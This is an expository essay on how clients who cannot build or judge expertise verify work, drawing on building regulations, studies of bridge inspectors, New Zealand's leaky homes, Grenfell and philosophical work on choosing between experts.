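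Instruments can find faults that nobody can see. To test a cable's insulation, an electrician typically applies 500 volts between its wires and measures the resistance, which should be at least a million ohms. A nail hidden under plaster gives a far lower reading if it touches two wires, though the meter won't show where the nail is. An electrician who belongs to an approved scheme can certify their own work without a council inspection. The client then relies on the electrician's honesty and on the scheme, which checks some of its members' work.

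The air-leakage test covers the whole house at once. The tester seals a large fan into the front doorway, closes the windows and runs the fan until the pressures inside and outside differ by 50 pascals. The tester then measures how much air the fan moves per hour to maintain that difference, and divides it by the total area of the house's walls, roof and ground floor. The current limit is 8 cubic metres an hour for each square metre. If this house has 300 square metres of outer surface and the fan moves 1,800 cubic metres an hour, the result is 6 and the house passes.

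The client can use this result without knowing how to seal the gap around a window, but does need to trust the meter. HM Government's *Approved Document L Volume 1* (2021) therefore calls for evidence that the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory has calibrated the equipment within the past 12 months or the period the manufacturer recommends. The tester may know little about calibrating meters and so, like the client, rely on someone else's expertise.

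A house that leaks little air needs working ventilation, or it will become damp, so the regulations require a separate test of the air flow from any mechanical ventilation in a new home. Elmhurst Energy, a certification body that also sells training, warns that a well-designed system may underperform if somebody sets it up badly, and that "nobody will know unless it's tested". Elmhurst has an interest in people believing this, but it is probably right, because an owner can hear a fan running without knowing how much air it moves.

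### The client signs

The builder has to notify the council within five days of finishing. The notice includes a statement, signed by the client, that the work complies with the regulations to the best of the client's knowledge. A client who can't build may not have much knowledge, so the signature adds little evidence. Signing is a good time for the client to ask whether anybody skipped an inspection.

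The council then has eight weeks to issue a completion certificate if it is satisfied, after taking all reasonable steps, that the work complies. By law, the certificate is "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" of compliance, and it must include a statement to that effect.

It is also evidence only about the regulations. Manchester City Council's *You must tell us when building work needs inspecting* warns that the council's visits "are not quality control or warranty inspections". An inspector may not comment on a scratched window or a kitchen in the wrong colour. To catch these defects, the client walks through the house, perhaps with a hired surveyor, and gives the builder a list of things to fix, known in Britain as a snagging list. The client can judge these defects fairly well, because most are visible and the contract describes what should be there.

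The builder also has to explain how to run the heating and ventilation. This matters because an owner who blocks the vents to stop a draught can make a sound house damp.

### Making somebody else pay for the fault

Clients also protect themselves by arranging for other people to lose money if the house is bad. The simplest way is to hold back part of the price. On a £400,000 house, the contract might let the client hold back 5%, or £20,000, and pay £10,000 of it at completion and the other £10,000 a year later, once the builder has fixed whatever has gone wrong. The client has to notice that a door sticks but doesn't need to know why. Holding back money does little about a shallow foundation, which probably won't show in the first year and could cost far more than £10,000 to repair.

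If a fault appears later, the client may be able to sue. Since 2022, owners in England have generally had 15 years to claim against those responsible for a new home that is unfit to live in. This gives the builder a reason to dig the foundations deep enough even when nobody is looking. Suppose a shallow trench saves him £4,000 but has a 30% chance of leading to a successful claim for £60,000. On average, the claim would cost him £18,000, far more than he saves. However, if he thinks there is only a one in five chance that his company will still exist to pay, the average cost falls to £3,600, which is less than he saves by cheating.

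A ten-year warranty backed by an insurer can protect a client whose builder has gone out of business. It also gives the insurer a reason to verify the house, which the insurer is better placed to do than the client because it can employ inspectors and compare builders' claims records. The insurer can also charge careless builders more. The client still has to read what the policy excludes.

Mortgage lenders are in a similar position. When a house is under construction, they often pay out in stages, after a valuer has confirmed how far the work has got. But the lender mainly needs the house to be worth more than the loan, so a defect such as a cold bedroom is the client's problem. If this client borrows £280,000, the house could lose almost £120,000 of its value and still be worth more than the loan.

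Licensing keeps people without a licence from doing the work at all. Britain requires gas fitters to be on a register but has traditionally let anyone trade as a builder. One reason may be that a faulty boiler can kill the people in the house, and compensation would come too late for them. But a licence shows only that someone once met a standard, not that they did this job carefully.

### Nobody can build all of it

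Green Building Advisor's *Thoughts for Owner-High-Performance Builders* is by an American who was building a house full-time with his wife. They put up the frame, fitted the windows and doors, and built the porch, but paid others to do the excavation, concrete, plumbing, electrical work, roofing, insulation and drywall.

If verifying a house required the competence to build all of it, this couple couldn't verify their own house, and neither could most professional builders. A defender of the strong same-competence claim could apply it to each part separately, so that only an electrician can check wiring and only a roofer can check a roof. This version is more plausible, but it no longer implies that the client has to take the house on trust, because the client can find a checker for each part.

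Checking the parts separately can miss faults where they meet. A carpenter fits floor joists of the right size, and an inspector passes them. A plumber later cuts a deep notch in one to make room for a pipe. The pipe doesn't leak, so it passes too, but the floor is now too weak. To prevent this, the regulations require each contractor to consider other work that directly relates to their own and report any concerns to the principal contractor, who coordinates the job. This helps only if the plumber knows enough about joists to be concerned.

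### Two inspectors and ten defects

Suppose the house has ten latent defects, and the client hires two inspectors who each catch 60% of such defects. The first leaves four. If the second inspector's misses are independent of the first's, he catches 60% of those four, leaving 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 defects on average. If both miss the same ones, the second inspection finds nothing new and four remain.

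Real inspectors usually fall in between. If the second inspector has a 70% chance of missing any defect that the first missed, 10 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8 defects remain on average.

A standard way to estimate the total number of defects is to multiply the lengths of the two inspectors' lists and divide by the number of defects that appear on both. Suppose the house has ten defects and each inspector finds six on average. If the inspectors work independently, about 3.6 defects appear on both lists, and the formula gives 6 × 6 / 3.6 = 10, which is correct. If they share the same blind spots, their lists are identical, and the formula gives 6 × 6 / 6 = 6. The client would then conclude that the inspectors had found everything, when they had missed four defects. Complete agreement may mean that the inspectors found every defect or that they share blind spots, perhaps because they trained under the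 same person, and the client can't tell which from the lists alone.

Different kinds of checks tend to miss different problems. A fan test may reveal a gap that an inspector missed, and an inspector may see a notched joist that doesn't affect the fan test. A second visual inspection of the finished rooms would probably add less than either.

### What the client still has to do

The client has to say what they want, because the regulations set only a minimum and nobody else knows how the client plans to live. A lawful house may have a kitchen too small for the family's table. Even obvious things may need to be specified. In the comments under the Green Building Advisor article, a builder with more than 37 years in the business says that an owner whose previous builder had charged extra for interior doors asked him whether her house would come with them. To avoid that charge, she needed a contract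 that mentioned doors, but she didn't need to know how to hang one.

The client also has to choose the checkers, or choose somebody to choose them. That means deciding whom to believe when experts disagree, which is hard for a layperson. But the client can easily find out, without any expertise, whether a surveyor's insurance is current or whether an electrician is on a scheme's public register.

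Finally, the client has to keep the checkers independent of the builder. A surveyor whom the builder recommends may be excellent, but one who gets most of their work from that builder could lose income by writing a damning report. The client can reduce this problem by finding the surveyor, paying the fee and receiving the report directly. It also helps to withhold the first inspector's list of defects from the second, who might otherwise spend the visit confirming them.

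The client could hire an architect to manage all this. But the client would then have to choose the architect and make sure the architect had no reason to side with the builder.

### Would this work for anything other than a house?

Inspectors also miss faults they were looking for, sometimes with terrible results. Still, people who can't build do get sound houses this way, relying on some features of housing that other kinds of work may lack.

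A person who cannot build a house can get a sound one partly because houses are alike. In a semi-detached house, for example, the builder normally has to have the wall between the neighbours tested for sound insulation. The regulations let him skip the test if he registers that he is using an approved wall design and follows it exactly. Evidence about the design then replaces a test of this wall, which is reasonable only because other people have already built walls to the same design.

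Many failures also become obvious eventually. The owner notices a cracked wall or a leaking roof, and a surveyor can often trace the cause. Even housing does less well where failures are harder to notice. A wall that loses more heat than its designer calculated doesn't crack, and the owner may blame a high heating bill on a cold winter. NHBC explains that the photographs of insulation were introduced because homes were not performing as designed. In March 2026, the ministry was still planning to call for evidence on the gap between designed and actual performance.

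People have also had time to turn past failures into rules. In 1968 a gas explosion in one flat brought down a whole corner of Ronan Point, a new tower block in London, and killed four people. Regulations have since required designers to prevent a local accident from causing a disproportionate collapse. Someone buying a flat today benefits from that rule even if they have never heard of Ronan Point. But this works only if somebody learns the right lesson from a failure and acts on it. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government, the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, blamed decades of failures by central government and the construction industry.

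Finally, a house is built in stages, so people can stop and inspect it, and most faults can be repaired if someone finds them in time.

Suppose a hospital commissions a new kind of program to decide which patients doctors should see first. It can copy some of the methods a client uses to get a sound house, such as checking in stages, hiring an independent tester and holding back part of the price. But the tester has no equivalent of a building code to show which faults have killed patients before. If the program ranks a patient too low and the patient dies, the staff may blame the illness, and it could take thousands of patients for anyone to notice a pattern. An insurer without past claims to study would have to guess at a premium. Wentworth's billionaire, who wants a cure for cancer, is worse off still, because no inspector could compare the half-finished research with a cure that already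 works.

The usual inspectors can check the drains and wiring of a house built with a new material as well as they can in any other house. For the walls, the client would have laboratory tests and an engineer's reasoning to go on, and might want to wait until another house made of the same material had stood through a few winters.

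## When do inspections miss what the owner cannot see?

A client who relies on inspectors has to hope that they notice faults, check against the right standard and have been given no reason to be lenient. Owners of American bridges, New Zealand apartments, a London tower block and insulated British homes all depended on inspectors, and inspectors badly failed some of them.

### Looking straight at the crack

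Bridges are a good place to test inspectors because researchers can find or plant the defects first, then send one inspector after another to look at the same steel. The US Federal Highway Administration ran a large test of this kind and reported it in *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001). In the test, 49 working inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges with identical sets of tools.

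In a routine inspection, an American inspector scores each main part of a bridge from 0 to 9. When several inspectors scored the same parts, they gave each part four or five different scores on average. From these results, the Federal Highway Administration predicted that only 68% of scores would fall within one point of the average. These differences affect funding as well as safety, because the federal government uses the scores to decide which repairs it will help pay for.

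The inspectors also did slower, close-up inspections, which are meant to find small defects. On an old riveted bridge, the researchers planted what looked like a crack at a weld and removed the head of a rivet. All 42 inspectors who did this task reported the failing paint, and 98% reported corrosion. Three reported the crack, and two reported the missing rivet head. It was dim under the bridge, but fewer than half of the inspectors used a torch.

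On another bridge, 44 inspectors examined welds that had seven crack-like marks. Between them they had 304 chances to report a mark and did so 12 times, or 3.9%. This rate may exaggerate the problem, because the marks were probably not cracks. The researchers later tested them with dye and magnetic particles, which should reveal real cracks, and got no response. An inspector who noticed a mark and correctly judged it harmless would have counted as missing it.

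The same bridge had loose bolts in three places, with nuts at least 4 millimetres clear of the steel they should have pressed against. Inspectors reported these in 31 of 128 chances (24%). This is better evidence of missed defects, since the nuts really were loose.

Some inspectors missed things because they never got close to them. Only 56% of inspectors examined more than three quarters of one important group of welds, and one man declined to use the lift and inspected the bridge through binoculars. Those who reported a crack-like mark had worked about 33 centimetres from the welds on average, and all of them had said they had little or no fear of heights.

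Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, tested inspectors on steel that was known to contain cracks. They hung pieces of steel from a frame about 25 feet above the ground to resemble a two-span bridge. They made some of the cracks by loading the steel repeatedly and cut others at rivet holes. Thirty inspectors went up in a lift and each spent about four hours examining the painted steel, which had 70 cracks.

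On average, the inspectors found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best inspector found 60 and the worst found 22. The number of false alarms ranged from 14 to 268, and inspectors who raised more of them did not tend to find more cracks. An inch-long crack had about a 50% chance of detection, and the chance did not reach 90% until a crack was five and a half inches long. Eleven of the inspectors also looked from the ground, where they found only 4% of the cracks on average, though the steel completely hid some of the cracks from below.

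All thirty inspectors missed the same three cracks, including one more than three inches long. If each inspector independently had a 35% chance of missing any given crack, the chance of all thirty missing it would be less than one in a trillion. Even if each had only a 10% chance of spotting it, all thirty would miss it just 4% of the time. So these three cracks were probably almost impossible to find by eye, and a second inspection of the same kind would likely have missed them too.

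New equipment may not solve the problem. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell also had people inspect the same steel using drones, and their results again varied widely.

More experienced inspectors did slightly worse in the thirty-inspector trial. The difference was small and may mean nothing, but the trial showed no clear benefit from experience. The most likely explanation is that inspectors get little feedback. Campbell and colleagues learned from talking to inspectors that most had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers. An inspector who misses an inch-long crack may never find out, because the bridge usually stays up.

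The failure was in the inspectors' search for cracks, and their employers were badly placed to notice it. The authorities had rules about inspectors' qualifications and training, but put little emphasis on testing whether an inspector could actually find a crack.

### Leaking with a certificate

Better inspectors would have helped less in New Zealand, where the rules themselves allowed bad houses. In the 1990s, "Mediterranean" style homes became popular there, especially in Auckland. They had smooth plaster walls, balconies and no eaves. Builders fixed flat panels to a frame, usually timber, then sealed the joints and coated the whole surface. As the materials moved, joints opened and rain got in.

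Older houses leaked too, but their builders expected some water to get past the outer wall and gave it a way out. Water that got behind the new panels was trapped, and the untreated timber then in common use rotted quickly. In *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) describe seeing large parts of timber frames that had rotted within two years of construction.

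The building law that came fully into effect in 1993 required a wall to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage the building, but left the method to the builder. The builder could follow an official example, which the council had to accept, or propose another method and satisfy the council "on reasonable grounds" that it would work.

Either route could lead to a leaky house. The official guidance accepted sealants for weatherproofing joints, and much of the industry treated sealants as sufficient without considering the rest of the wall. Hunn and colleagues saw many leaks that came from relying on sealants, which were often badly applied.

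But the failed cladding had largely come in by the second route. Councils lacked the skills to judge every new product, so they relied on written appraisals from outside specialists. The country's building research association had issued about 26 appraisals of cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific weatherproofing tests that supported them. The association's recent certificates stated that a product would meet the rules, or help to meet them, if it was designed, installed and maintained as the certificate required. They left open whether people on an ordinary building site would meet those conditions, which was a large part of what the council needed to know.

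The law did not require the council to inspect anything during construction. Hunn and colleagues found little evidence of inspectors checking the flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints, before panels covered them. People in the industry explained that inspection fees were too low to pay for the visit. Some councils also judged their staff by how many approvals they issued and how quickly.

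An inspector who applied these rules perfectly could still have passed a house that was going to rot. His false acceptance rate for a fault the rules allowed would be close to 100%, however carefully he worked. Some leaky homes did break the rules, because builders had fitted flashings badly or left them out, but councils and private certifiers had approved many of these too. Distressed owners asked Hunn and colleagues how a nearly new building with a compliance certificate could need such expensive repairs.

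The people who could have changed the rules learned of the damage late. The rot was inside the walls. Owners worried about the value of their homes and builders about being sued, so neither had much reason to talk. Most legal cases seem to have been settled, many confidentially. Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* records that the building regulator's chairman later apologised for not having told the responsible minister before 30 April 2002. Yet Vancouver had stopped most construction with one of the same cladding types in January 1996, after its own apartments leaked.

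Nobody knew how many homes were affected. One surveying company's records of 287 homes suggested that about 60% let in an unacceptable amount of water. But the company also did repair work, and critics thought its sample was unrepresentative.

Hunn and colleagues roughly estimated the cost by assuming that half of the new apartments with this cladding would need repairs costing NZ$20,000 each. They thought builders were completing between 1,200 and 2,400 such apartments a year, so repairs would cost NZ$12 million to NZ$24 million for each year of construction, or up to NZ$240 million for a decade. The press was already suggesting a total of more than NZ$1 billion.

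In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the cost for affected homes of all kinds was about NZ$11.3 billion. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that building experts thought the government had seriously underestimated the problem.

New Zealand has since changed its rules, but some new houses still leak. BRANZ's *industry perceptions* (2020), from the same research association, cites several recent studies that found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old.

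### The boards in the fire test

The New Zealand appraisals may have been honest but too generous. Before the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London tower block, manufacturers deceived the people who relied on their tests. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in insulation and aluminium panels with a plastic core, and the fire spread up the outside. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024.

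Celotex supplied most of the insulation. To sell it for tall buildings, the company wanted it to pass a large-scale fire test, in which a laboratory builds a section of wall, lights a fire at the bottom and measures the temperature higher up. The first wall failed. For the second, in May 2014, Celotex added fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors. The wall passed, and the laboratory's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, had been complicit.

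Arconic, which made the panels, knew from its own tests that they burned much more dangerously when folded into box shapes than when riveted flat. It kept this from the British Board of Agrément, the organisation that certified them. The inquiry also blamed the Board for being too ready to accommodate the manufacturers, who were its paying customers.

According to the inquiry, the local council's building control department did not properly examine the design or the choice of materials.

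A wall like this had passed several checks on paper, but a false statement at the start can pass through every check if each relies on the one before. A laboratory had tested a product, a certifier had written about it, designers had chosen it and building control had approved the work.

The inquiry was also concerned that private building control firms have to win business from the people whose work they check. It recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest in the outcome should carry out building control.

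The government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations in February 2025, though some only in principle. The most ambitious was for a single regulator covering construction products, building control and several other functions. In January 2026, the government moved the Building Safety Regulator, created after the fire, from the Health and Safety Executive to a separate body. It described this as a step towards the single regulator, which was then still a proposal.

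### Insulation from a certified installer

At about the same time, another British system of certified work was failing in thousands of homes. The government required energy suppliers to pay for insulating houses, often at no cost to householders. Installers had to be certified, and a government-endorsed scheme called TrustMark was meant to protect householders from bad work.

In October 2025, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported on two recent programmes. It estimated from inspections of a sample of homes that 98% of external wall insulation jobs, or between 22,000 and 23,000 homes, had major problems that needed fixing. The share for internal wall insulation was 29%. Many of the faults could cause damp and mould if nobody corrected them, and about 6% of the external jobs posed an immediate risk to health or safety, such as exposed live wiring.

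A householder looking at fresh render could easily have thought the job was fine, and a certificate would not have been much better evidence. Suppose only 2% of jobs are sound, and an auditor passes 95% of sound jobs and half of the unsound ones. A pass would leave the householder less than 4% confident that the job was sound, because nearly all of the jobs that passed would be bad. A pass from an equally careless checker left the client about 94% confident when most houses were sound. If the auditor missed only a tenth of the bad jobs, the householder's confidence would rise to about 16%.

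The Audit Office gave several reasons for the bad work, including subcontractors who lacked the skills or certification, confusion over which standards applied, and firms that cut corners. The system for catching it was also weak. Several organisations shared responsibility for quality, and certification bodies earned fees from the installers they were supposed to check. The larger programme began in 2022, but the department in charge did not learn how widespread the problem was until late 2024.

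The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reviewed the audit and, in January 2026, called for the Serious Fraud Office to get involved. Fraud may explain some of the bad jobs, but an honest installer who never learned to seal the top edge of the insulation could cause the same damp.

The audit of finished work failed. Once somebody inspected a proper sample of homes, the faults were not especially hard to find.

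### Would a more expert owner have caught these faults?

The bridge owners probably could not have identified the better inspectors by their licences or experience. About 17% of the inspectors on the riveted bridge held a professional engineer's licence, and FHWA found no clear connection between the licence and the results. None of the few inspectors who found a planted defect held the licence. On the bridge with the loose bolts, the inspectors who reported no defects averaged more than 14 years of experience, compared with about ten for the whole group.

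These numbers are too small to show that engineers or veterans are worse at finding defects, but they don't support the idea that someone who could design a bridge would therefore notice a crack in one. An expert owner might have done more good by insisting that the inspector bring a torch and use the lift, and an owner with no engineering knowledge could have insisted on the same things.

The leaky homes suggest that being able to build a thing is not enough to verify it. Hunn and colleagues found that many of the people who built those homes did not know why flashings mattered, and some did not know whether a wall needed them at all. An owner with the same skills as these builders would have approved the same walls.

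A retired builder who knew the older methods might have asked where the water would go once it got behind the panels. An accountant who had read about the apartments in Vancouver might have asked the same question, but would have had more trouble judging the answer. This fits the moderate version of the same-competence claim, because somebody had to know how such a wall fails but did not need to be able to build one.

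Buyers could also avoid the problem without knowing any of this, by choosing a conventional house from a large housebuilding company. Hunn and colleagues noted that these companies, which repeated standard designs, generally did not have these leaks. Their buyers benefited from designs that had already kept earlier houses dry.

At Grenfell, even an expert owner could not have learned about Celotex's extra boards from the test report, because it left them out. But someone with no knowledge of fire could have compared the descriptions of the tested wall and the tower's wall and asked why they differed. The tested wall had cement-based outer panels, while the tower had aluminium ones with a plastic core, and the result applied only to the wall as tested. It would have helped to know that this comparison mattered, and the project's architects and other specialists were much better placed to know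 that. But the inquiry found that they had tended to assume somebody else was responsible for fire safety.

Expertise would probably have helped the insulation customers most. A householder who knew how rain gets behind insulation might have spotted a bad edge under the roof while the installers were still there. But the inspectors who later found the faults did not have to come from the firms that had caused them, and one competent inspector whom the installer had neither chosen nor paid would have served most householders well.

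None of the four cases supports the strong version of the claim. In three of them, people who could do the work did it badly or approved bad work, and in the fourth, qualified inspectors missed what they were looking for. Independent checks would have helped with the fire tests and the insulation. They would have done little for the bridges, where nobody had a reason to hide the cracks and the inspectors needed to find out how often they missed them.

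Campbell and colleagues suggest giving bridge inspectors a practical exam on steel with known cracks. One possible pass mark is finding 70% of the cracks, and the average inspector in their trial would have failed. They also consider setting a higher mark for longer cracks or more dangerous types, and counting false alarms, since an inspector could otherwise do well by reporting a crack everywhere. An engineer would have to design the exam and keep the cracks' positions secret, but a bridge's owner could then compare two inspectors' scores without being able to recognise a crack.

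## How can a layperson tell which expert to trust?

A homeowner finds a crack in a bedroom wall and calls two surveyors. One says the foundation is sinking and needs £30,000 of work, and the other says the plaster has shrunk and needs filler. The homeowner can't judge the foundation, so they have to decide which surveyor to believe.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem and traces it back to Plato's question about recognising a doctor. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on and no time to become an expert, but still has to choose. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. Similarly, a juror who didn't see a crime can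 find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell too. "The clay under this wall has dried out" is esoteric for the owner, although the words are easy to understand. "This crack isn't in your photograph from 2019" is exoteric. Much of what the surveyors say will be esoteric, so the owner needs other evidence. Goldman considers five kinds: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, how third parties rate them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before.

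### Watching the experts argue

When two surveyors disagree, a novice who can't follow their arguments can still see whether each one answers the other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other has no reply to several, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more. He doesn't claim that the better debater is right, and he warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

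Thomas Grundmann, in a later work also cited as *Experts*, doubts that this kind of evidence carries much weight. He describes a German television debate from January 2019 about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars were harmful at the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, argued that they couldn't be, because smokers inhale a concentration a million times higher and would die within months if they were. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann responded awkwardly, citing numbers from many studies. Köhler was quick and his argument matched common sense, and viewers didn't know what to think.

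Both men were professors, but Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field agreed with him. Köhler ran a hospital and had never done such research. According to Grundmann, viewers could have learned this from Wikipedia.

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters always to outshine genuine experts, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. This seems right about televised debates. The owner of the cracked wall can make the contest fairer by sending each surveyor's objections to the other in writing, with a week to answer. The owner can also check the exoteric claims, which take no expertise to judge. If one surveyor insists that the crack is new but it appears in an old photograph, the owner has caught a mistake.

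### What a second opinion adds

Suppose a third surveyor also says that the foundation is sinking. Goldman shows how to calculate what this agreement is worth. Let *H* be the claim that the foundation is sinking, *X* the first surveyor's statement that it is, and *Y* the third surveyor's agreement. Writing P(*X* | *H*) for the chance that the first surveyor says this if it is true, the odds on *H* after hearing both surveyors are:

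prior odds × P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)

If the owner starts with even odds and the first surveyor is right 80% of the time, the first fraction is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The last fraction depends on how likely the third surveyor is to agree when the first is right, compared with when the first is wrong. All the surveyors in this table are right about 80% of the time:

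| The third surveyor | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Chance that the foundation is sinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects independently | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1, about 94% |
| Had the same teacher as the first | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1, about 86% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1, still 80% |
| Reads the first one's report looking for mistakes | 78% | 10% | about 31 to 1, about 97% |

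A second surveyor who copies the first adds no evidence, because he would have agreed even if the first were wrong. The same is true if he copies only some of the time. If he agrees 40% of the time whether the first surveyor is right or wrong, the ratio of those two probabilities is still 1, so his agreement doesn't make the first surveyor any more likely to be right.

So a client can't simply side with the majority. If five surveyors all copy one leader and two independent surveyors disagree with them, the odds are 16 to 4 in favour of the two. Goldman, for example, wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

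*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) calls it a widespread assumption that pieces of evidence are stronger when they are independent. The last row of the table is an exception to this. The surveyor who looks for mistakes relies heavily on the first report but catches most of its errors, so this surveyor's agreement is worth more than an independent surveyor's.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) objects to Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. He says that the principle isn't true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

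A follower can add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose that half of all surveyors are right 90% of the time and the other half only guess. If the owner can't tell which kind the first surveyor is, the surveyor's opinion that the foundation is sinking makes it 70% likely that it is. The neighbour knows nothing about foundations but has watched local surveyors for years, and is four times as likely to follow a good one as a guesser. If the neighbour follows this surveyor, the chance that the surveyor is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the foundation is sinking rises from 70% to 82%.

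Goldman's formula can handle this case, because the neighbour is more likely to share the surveyor's opinion when it is true. But it would be a mistake to ignore someone's opinion just because they got it from somebody else. Coady still finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and uses economists' work on information cascades to show it. In a cascade, people who choose one after another start copying earlier choices instead of using their own information, so the hundredth person to hire a popular surveyor may know no more than the third.

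Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* offers a rule that is easier to apply. If someone could have predicted with certainty that two experts would agree, their shared opinion counts as only one expert's opinion. So before calling a third surveyor, the owner can ask whether this one has any real chance of disagreeing with the first.

That question can be hard to answer for a whole science. Levy points out that scientists constantly rely on one another, and usually should. A biologist trusts evolutionary theory partly because other people have tested it. People who deny climate change say climatologists have copied one another, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field well can tell healthy reliance from uncritical copying. The owner is in a better position, because it takes no expertise to ask who trained the third surveyor or to keep the first report from that surveyor.

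### Qualifications and reputations

Goldman treats degrees, licences and professional ratings as a kind of agreement, since experts award them to people who have mastered what the experts consider fundamental. These credentials are easy to check, but people on both sides of a lasting dispute often have them. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who allied himself with people spreading doubt about established science.

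A qualification is also better evidence of an expert's past competence than of their reliability on today's question. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS. An expert may also be judging something outside their field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. This can be hard for a layperson to notice because the boundaries between fields aren't obvious. For example, William Happer, who denies that people are causing climate change, is a physicist, but so are many climate scientists.

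A layperson who wants to know what most experts think must first know who the experts are. Grundmann recognises that this risks being circular, and suggests starting with membership of the scientific community. When that community works properly, it admits people with training or talent, makes them compete and rewards rigour. Laypeople can treat its members as experts in a minimal sense, then follow the consensus among them. They should stop doing so if they learn, perhaps from journalists, that a field has excluded dissenters or tolerated fraud.

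This would have given German viewers a good answer in 2019. It is less useful to the owner of the cracked wall, because no scientific community has studied that wall. The owner could learn what researchers think about cracks in general and still not know what caused this one.

### Who gains from the answer

If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice with no other evidence should trust the other. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies' analysts may have skewed their results, or the companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs that already looked good. Either way, a reader should give less weight to a favourable conclusion when the drug's maker paid for it.

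If the owner learns that the first surveyor works for a firm that repairs foundations, that is a reason to discount the £30,000 diagnosis, though the surveyor may still be right. If the same surveyor had recommended filler, the owner could have been fairly confident in the advice, because it would have lost the firm a job.

Often both experts have something to gain. Levy notes that people who deny climate change accuse climatologists of protecting their grants, and that scientists do care about grants and prestige. He doesn't think the pressures on the two sides are equal, but says a novice who is unsure can't weigh them. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may get used to exaggerating their evidence, and a novice who asks another member of the same field will hear the same exaggeration.

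### Waiting for the eclipse

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but he points out that judging whether the expert was right in the past seems to require the expertise the novice lacks.

Alvin Goldman points out that a statement can be esoteric (impossible for a novice to check) at one time and exoteric (open to anyone to check) at another. He imagines somebody predicting a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, when he was writing, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. An astronomer whose predictions repeatedly come true must know something that other people don't, and a novice can work this out without learning any astronomy. Luck is a poor explanation, since somebody who picks a day of the year at random has only a one in 365 chance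 of being right.

People who have no idea how to fix an air conditioner can still see whether it works after the engineer has left.

The owner can also ask each surveyor to predict in writing how wide the crack will be in a year, then measure it every month with a ruler. The crack should keep widening if the foundation is still sinking, but stay much the same if only the plaster has shrunk. On clay, a crack may open in a dry summer and close in winter, so they should agree beforehand on when to compare the predictions with the measurements. The owner can't use this test if waiting a year would be dangerous, and even if they can, one prediction from each surveyor is a very short track record.

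A juror can't look up how often the expert witnesses in a trial have been right. Grundmann adds that fields like history, mathematics and philosophy don't make predictions that laypeople could check, and that scientists often confirm theirs in laboratories, with results that laypeople can't understand. Levy points out that a success may not show what the layperson needs to know. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing.

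In public disputes, people may not agree on what happened. Levy's example is COVID-19 lockdowns. They probably prevented many deaths from the virus and probably caused other harms, but both effects are hard to measure. He argues that disputes don't usually last when the record is easy to interpret.

Goldman's argument requires only that novices can judge some experts' track records. If novices can identify a few real experts by their predictions, those experts can vouch for their students and colleagues. This would justify some of the trust people place in qualifications and the majority view.

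### When everyone can see the records

Short track records can be misleading. If twenty surveyors each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is about a 47% chance that at least one gets all five right. With ten questions, the chance that at least one gets them all right falls to about 2%.

Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, shows that early luck can also spoil experts' judgement of one another. She simulated scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each of a hundred rounds, every scientist tosses the coin and updates their estimate, some more carelessly than others. They can all see how well the others' estimates have predicted the tosses so far.

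In one version, the scientists judge each other but form their estimates alone. In the other, they also take advice from the colleagues with the best records, ranging from the top 5% for the choosiest scientists to the top half for the least choosy. Over 600 runs, the scientists who took advice were less accurate on average than those who worked alone. How much they relied on a colleague was also a much less reliable sign of that colleague's accuracy.

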